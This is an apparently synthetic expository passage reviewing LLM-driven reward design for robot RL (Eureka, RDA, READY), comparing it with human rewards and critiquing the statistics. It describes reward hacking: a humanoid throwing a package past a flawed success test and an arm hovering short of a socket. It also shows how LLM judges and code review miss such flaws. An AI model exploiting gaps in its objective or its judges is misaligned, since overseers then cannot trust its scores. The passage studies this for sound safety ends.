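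Any reward that all four answers receive equally cancels out. If all four are wrong by a wide margin, each gets −1.5 for its solution, so the answer check gives the model nothing to learn from. A reward that counts reasoning lines can still differ between them, so it works as a dense reward alongside a sparse one, much like a reward for moving closer to a goal.

A person could have written this candidate in a few minutes, and none of the three base rewards has a term for reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a search can improve on a basic human reward, but not how well a person would have done with 50 attempts and the same ranked results.

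Part of the gain also comes from formatting. The main measure counts a correct number outside the solution block as a failure. When Ahmadi and colleagues accepted a number from anywhere in the text, the score for the version with the top three candidates rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the best. They do not report this looser score for the base rewards alone, or any score for Llama before this training, so it is hard to tell how much better the model became at maths.

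The search chose among candidates using the same 1,319 test questions that supply the final results. For an accuracy near 65%, sampling error on that many questions has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Combined with variation between training runs, this error would inflate the best score among 50 equally good candidates by up to about five points. That is well short of the 22-point difference, but using separate questions for the search would have avoided the problem.

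The control's collapse to 2.4% doesn't support Ahmadi and colleagues' conclusion that the ranked feedback, rather than simply adding five rewards, produced the gain. The control's five randomly drawn candidates included one that gives extra reward for correct answers with very short reasoning. On its own, that candidate had cut accuracy to 3%, because the model learned to skip the reasoning and guess. Only three of the 50 candidates did damage on that scale, and 72% of random draws of five would have missed all three. The control also tests how the researchers selected finished candidates, not how feedback helped to write them. A proper test would have Kimi K2 write 50 candidates without feedback and then combine the best five.

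### Which side the comparisons favour

The benchmarks' learning settings were tuned for the human rewards, so Eureka might have done better with settings tuned for its own. Ma and colleagues noticed that training curves were less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, and they suspect the settings are the reason.

This handicap is probably smaller than it sounds, because Eureka scores every candidate under those same settings and so keeps the rewards that suit them. Eureka is still limited in that it could change only the reward, and not the settings, which people had adjusted to fit the human rewards.

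The number of attempts favors the searched rewards. Eureka selected each published reward from up to 400 candidates. READY revised five programs in five ways over seven generations, producing 175 candidates per method, not counting the initial ones. Nobody recorded how many attempts went into the human rewards. The search also scores every candidate on the task metric F and keeps those that raise it, while the human designer may never have computed F.

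Testing many rewards also inflates the best score through luck. Suppose a search tests 80 equally good rewards, each with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs. The best score will be about 74%, but new policies trained on the winning reward will average near 50%. The retraining by Ma and colleagues corrects for this. The repeated runs in the GSM8K study do too, except for any luck that comes from reusing the test questions. The table that ranks ARBO and its rivals has no such correction.

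Retraining doesn't remove all of the luck if researchers then use the new results to choose between several searches. In the same example, the average of five new runs still has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the best of five such averages would be about five points too high. Training once more after the last choice would remove this bias.

Reporting the best score can still be reasonable. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that someone who only wants a working policy can keep the one from the search, whether or not its reward would work again. They therefore report results on the training seed used in the search separately from results on four new seeds. On the quadcopter and the cabinet, some rewards did considerably better on the search seed than on the new ones. A fair comparison of the best policies would also give the human reward many training runs and keep its best policy.

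Ma and colleagues' scoring may favour Eureka because they saved ten checkpoints while training each new policy and used the best one. They treated the human rewards the same way, but this rule raises the result more for rewards whose scores fluctuate more. If two rewards lead to the same average level, but checkpoint scores vary by 10 points with one and 5 points with the other, the best of ten could be up to 8 points higher for the first. Eureka's curves were less smooth, so some of its lead on the two-handed tasks could come from this rule.

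Newer searches have a further advantage over the original. The Isaac and two-handed benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so that data probably contained little about them. The human rewards have been public code since then, and a newer backbone model may have been trained on them. A search using such a model might start from a partly memorized human reward. That is good engineering, but the resulting reward is then partly the human designer's work, as it openly is with READY.

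### The missing test

None of these comparisons gives people the same number of training runs and the same metric as the search. Such a test could use tasks that are new enough for no reward to be public, and compare four ways of spending 80 training runs:

- A person writes and revises rewards, with the training logs and scores that Eureka's language model would get.
- A language model does the same without help.
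- A person writes one reward, and a numerical optimiser uses the 80 runs to tune its parameters.
- A person writes one reward, and an optimiser tunes the settings of the learning algorithm instead.

Researchers would then train several new policies with each final reward and report the results for all the people and all the searches, not just the best of each.

The first two groups would show whether the language model is better at design or just gets more attempts. The third would show how much of its advantage comes from the numbers. MORSE comes close to the third group, but it compares its fitted weights with an expert's, not with a searched program. In Ma and colleagues' throwing example, changing two numbers nearly doubled the success rate, which suggests that the third group could do well. If tuned human structures matched the language model's programs across many tasks, a designer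 could write the terms by hand and have a machine tune only the numbers.

The test would be expensive but feasible. If the final scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference at two standard errors would take about 32 people and 32 searches. *RF-Agent* reports 27 card-minutes per candidate for the Isaac tasks, so 80 runs for each of the 32 people would take about 1,150 card-hours per task. Each person could train 16 candidates at a time, as Eureka does, and would need five working sessions. The participants' time would probably cost more than the computing.

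## When a high task score is not what was wanted

The comparisons of searched and human rewards all assume that a higher task score F means a better policy. That assumption matters more in an automated search than in hand design, because the search writes the reward R and the main thing people still decide is F. Eureka also picks its final reward by score alone, whereas most people who write rewards by hand watch the trained agent and can reject a policy that scores well but looks wrong.

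A search is also more likely to exploit any gap between F and what people want. Suppose one candidate in 50 trains a policy that exploits a flaw in F and gets a perfect score, while no other candidate scores above 0.8. Someone who tries four candidates has an 8% chance of finding such an exploit. A search of 80 candidates has an 80% chance, and a search of 400 is almost certain to find one. Because the search returns the highest-scoring candidate, it returns an exploit whenever it finds one.

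### Reward hacking that F detects, and reward hacking that it rewards

*Reward hacking* means that a policy earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Often the policy exploits only R. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward program for a robot arm plugging a charger into a socket. At every step, the program rewards the arm for gripping the charger, aligning it and bringing it close. By its formula, an arm that holds the charger perfectly aligned two centimetres short of the socket earns about 6.1 per step, out of a maximum of 6.8 without success. In one of the paper's examples, the arm hovered in front of the socket until time ran out. Its success rate was zero, so any search that checks F can detect the problem.

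A search has no such warning when R and F are both high but the behaviour is wrong. It keeps that candidate as the best so far and builds the next round on it.

Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package instead, but was still scored as successful 95% of the time.

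The success test compares the horizontal positions of the package and the target, and it counts a success and ends the episode when they are within ten centimetres of each other. The test ignores height and speed, so a package that flies over the target passes. Going by the printed size and density, the package is 80 centimetres wide but weighs only about 2.6 kilograms, which makes it easy to throw.

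A designer could fix the test by requiring the package to be on the floor and at rest. That would rule out a throw over the target, but not a kick that happens to stop in the right place. Designers can only fix faults that someone has seen or anticipated.

### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues built a system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), that looks at the behaviour as well as the numbers. It uses GPT-5 as a vision-language model, meaning one that takes images as well as text. A search works like this:

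1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, five for the charger and seven for the package.
2. It writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy on each program and records three episodes.
4. The model examines images from each episode, along with the logged reward terms. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes down its reasons.
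5. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score.
6. The model rewrites the subtask that contributed most to the unintended behaviour, if there is one, and then revises the reward code.

In the published package example, the humanoid leaned its upper body against the package and pushed. The model scored hand contact at 0.5 and rewrote that subtask to require both palms on the package's rear face. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the chest alone earns almost no reward for progress.

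On this task, the success rate reached 100% within the first two rounds, when the policy's score for following the instruction was still about 0.30. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68. If F alone had guided the search, there would have been no reason to run those later rounds.

The tests covered 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. RDA ran five rounds, with four candidates per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same model and budget. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure *alignment*, they used a second model, GPT-4.1, to rate videos by how well the behaviour matched the instruction, and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

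| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Human, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Both automated methods achieved higher success rates than the human rewards. On ManiSkill, nearly all of Eureka's lead over the dense human rewards comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and rolling a ball. RDA's lead over Eureka comes from plugging in a charger, which no other method ever did. On the remaining 11 tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA (0.95 against 0.92).

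On HumanoidBench, Eureka's policies succeeded more often than RDA's but followed the instructions less well. On the package task, both methods almost always succeeded, but alignment was 0.67 for RDA and 0.29 for Eureka.

The low alignment of the human rewards on HumanoidBench is weak evidence against their designers. The benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some. The designers never saw these instructions, such as the one to push the package with both hands.

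An ablation on the charger and package tasks suggests that judging the behaviour matters most. Adding this step to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then added only 0.02 to alignment. Lee and colleagues report that this also raised success to 1.00, but in their full results the success rates for the same two tasks are 0.67 and 1.00, which average about 0.83, so the gain in success may not be real.

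### How far to trust the judge

RDA selects candidates by the judge's score, so the search maximises that score instead of F. It can therefore exploit anything the judge misses.

Unless the benchmark's success test is broken, the humanoid basketball task shows that the final judge, GPT-4.1, can be badly wrong. It gave RDA's policy a perfect alignment score of 1.00, which is supposed to mean that the robot achieved every goal as intended, but the policy's success rate was zero. Lee and colleagues observed that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws at the basket. If the judge had given that task a 0, RDA's average alignment on HumanoidBench would fall from 0.70 to 0.45, just below Eureka's 0.47.

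The charger has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with an alignment of 1.00 and a success rate of 0.67. The opposite happened with Eureka's policy for standing a peg upright, which succeeded every time but got an alignment of only 0.46. Either the policy did something odd or the judge misread the video, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

The judge inside the search has weaknesses of its own:

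- It is generous to failures. In the printed examples, the arm that never plugged in the charger averages 0.70 over its subtasks, and the humanoid that never got the package close enough to the target averages 0.64. A tidy failure could therefore beat a clumsy success.
- It sees 20 images per query. If a query covers a humanoid episode of 500 steps, that is one image every 25 steps, which could miss a brief kick.
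- Its prompt tells it to support its scores with the values of the reward terms. If a term measures the wrong thing, the judge gets the same wrong information as the policy.

The printed charger example also contains two conflicting diagnoses. In one, the arm carries the charger to the socket and hovers there. In the other, it aligns the charger in the air without bringing it towards the socket. The two texts may come from different candidates, but a revision based on the wrong diagnosis could waste a round of training.

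Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for the final ratings because GPT-5 might favour its own work. This was sensible, but both models come from OpenAI and may share biases. The comparison also favoured RDA, because RDA selected for something close to the final measure while Eureka selected for task success.

The ratings are probably less precise than they seem. According to the description, each task's score is the average of 60 ratings, divided by 5. The lowest possible score would then be 0.2, yet several scores are 0.00. Every printed per-task score is a multiple of 1/24, which would fit six ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 in quarters.

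Lee and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4.1's judgments with people's. A simple check would be to show people a sample of the same videos and count how often their judgments match GPT-4.1's, especially on videos where the alignment and success results differ.

### Feedback from people who watch

People can also judge the results during the search. Ma and colleagues tried this with the humanoid runner, where F is forward speed. GPT-4 received a person's comments in everyday language instead of the training summary, and wrote one program per round instead of 16. In one comment, the person compared the robot's gait to a duck walk, with the torso very low. After the next revision, the robot hopped on one foot, and the person asked for upright running.

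Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with the feedback and one of the policy from the best ordinary Eureka reward. Fifteen of the students preferred the policy trained with feedback, although it was about a quarter slower (5.58 compared with 7.53).

If viewers had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the slower runner is about 53% to 89%, which barely supports the claim that most viewers do.

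The larger limitation is that all 20 people judged the same pair of policies, produced from one series of comments. More viewers would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't show whether another person's comments would work as well. A duck walk is also easy to spot and describe, unlike a grip that is slightly too weak. REvolve's human ratings, which covered three tasks, support the same conclusion.

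Even so, one pair shows that F can rank two policies in the opposite order from most viewers. Any search that maximised speed would have rejected the slower runner.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Another approach keeps the written reward but has the robot take it less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is much better evidence of what they want in those situations than in others.

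Let w be the reward the designer really intends and v the one they wrote. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) · P(w)

and the model of the designer is

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · G)

where G is the return, measured by the intended reward w, of the behaviour that v produces in the designer's test environment. The number β sets how reliably designers choose rewards that work there.

A delivery robot has a written reward of −1 per metre on any surface. In the test building, the direct route crosses five metres of carpet and a detour covers eight metres of tile, so the written reward sends the robot over the carpet. If the designer's true penalty for carpet were 20 per metre, the direct route would have a penalty of 100 and the detour 8, and the designer would probably have written a different reward. With β = 0.1 and only these two routes to choose between, such a designer would write a reward that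 sends the robot over the carpet about one time in 10,000. A designer who minds carpet no more than tile would do so 57% of the time, so the robot can be confident that carpet is fine.

Now the robot moves to a building with a flower bed. The test building had none, so the written reward is equally consistent with an intended penalty of 1 or 20 per metre of flowers. A shortcut through four metres of flowers would carry a penalty of 4 or 80, and a detour over tile carries a penalty of 8. A robot that takes the reward literally goes through the flowers, while one that plans for the largest plausible penalty takes the detour. In grid-world experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a cautious planner of this kind avoided lava that was not on the designer's test map.

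The assumption about designers is realistic, since many participants in the food-and-water study wrote rewards that worked in one layout and failed in another. But the robot needs a variable that separates flower beds from floors, and some prior idea of how bad crossing flower beds might be. A planner that always plans for the worst case will also reject many harmless shortcuts.

The same reasoning applies to F. Whoever wrote the ten-centimetre test for the package probably pictured a robot pushing it, so the test is weak evidence about packages in flight. Eureka does not account for this and optimizes F as written.

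### What reading the code catches

A common argument for reward programs is that people can oversee them by reading them. Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's code as clean and easy to inspect, and contrast it with a human-written reward for pushing a block with two hands. The human program is full of commented-out lines, probably left over from trial and error, but the remaining code just adds three terms.

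Eureka's program for the same task is tidier, but a careful reader can find a flaw in it. The block has two handles, and each should reach its own target, but the program measures both distances from the block's centre. If the targets are 40 centimetres apart, the reward is slightly higher with the centre on one target than with it halfway between them.

RDA's revised package program contains another misleading term, the contact score, which measures how close each hand is to the centre of the package's rear face rather than whether the hand touches the package. Two palms flat against the package, 20 centimetres to either side of that point, score 0.36 each, while two hands hovering a centimetre behind the package, five centimetres to either side, score 0.76. GPT-4's inverted spin penalty also has a formula that doesn't match its name.

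Reading the code also helped in the experiment with the humanoid runner. The person giving feedback compared two versions, noticed that GPT-4 had removed the penalty for a low torso, and asked for it back. But the person didn't mention a bug in the same program. Its penalty for jumping added up the readings for all the simulated robots, so every robot got the same penalty at each step, however it moved. The bug was still in the final version, whose policy most viewers preferred.

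A reader can work out which behaviour a program rewards, but not which behaviour training will produce. The duck walk appeared under a program that rewarded an upright torso, and a person noticed it only by watching the robot. The result also depends on the learning algorithm, which isn't part of the reward code. A long search produces far more programs than anyone will read, so in practice people would read only the winner. RDA now uses a vision-language model to select that winner, and nobody can check the model line by line.

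Someone with time to read only one piece of code should probably read F, because each task has only one F, it is usually short, and every candidate in the search depends on it. In the package task, a reader can see the line that ignores height before any training run starts.
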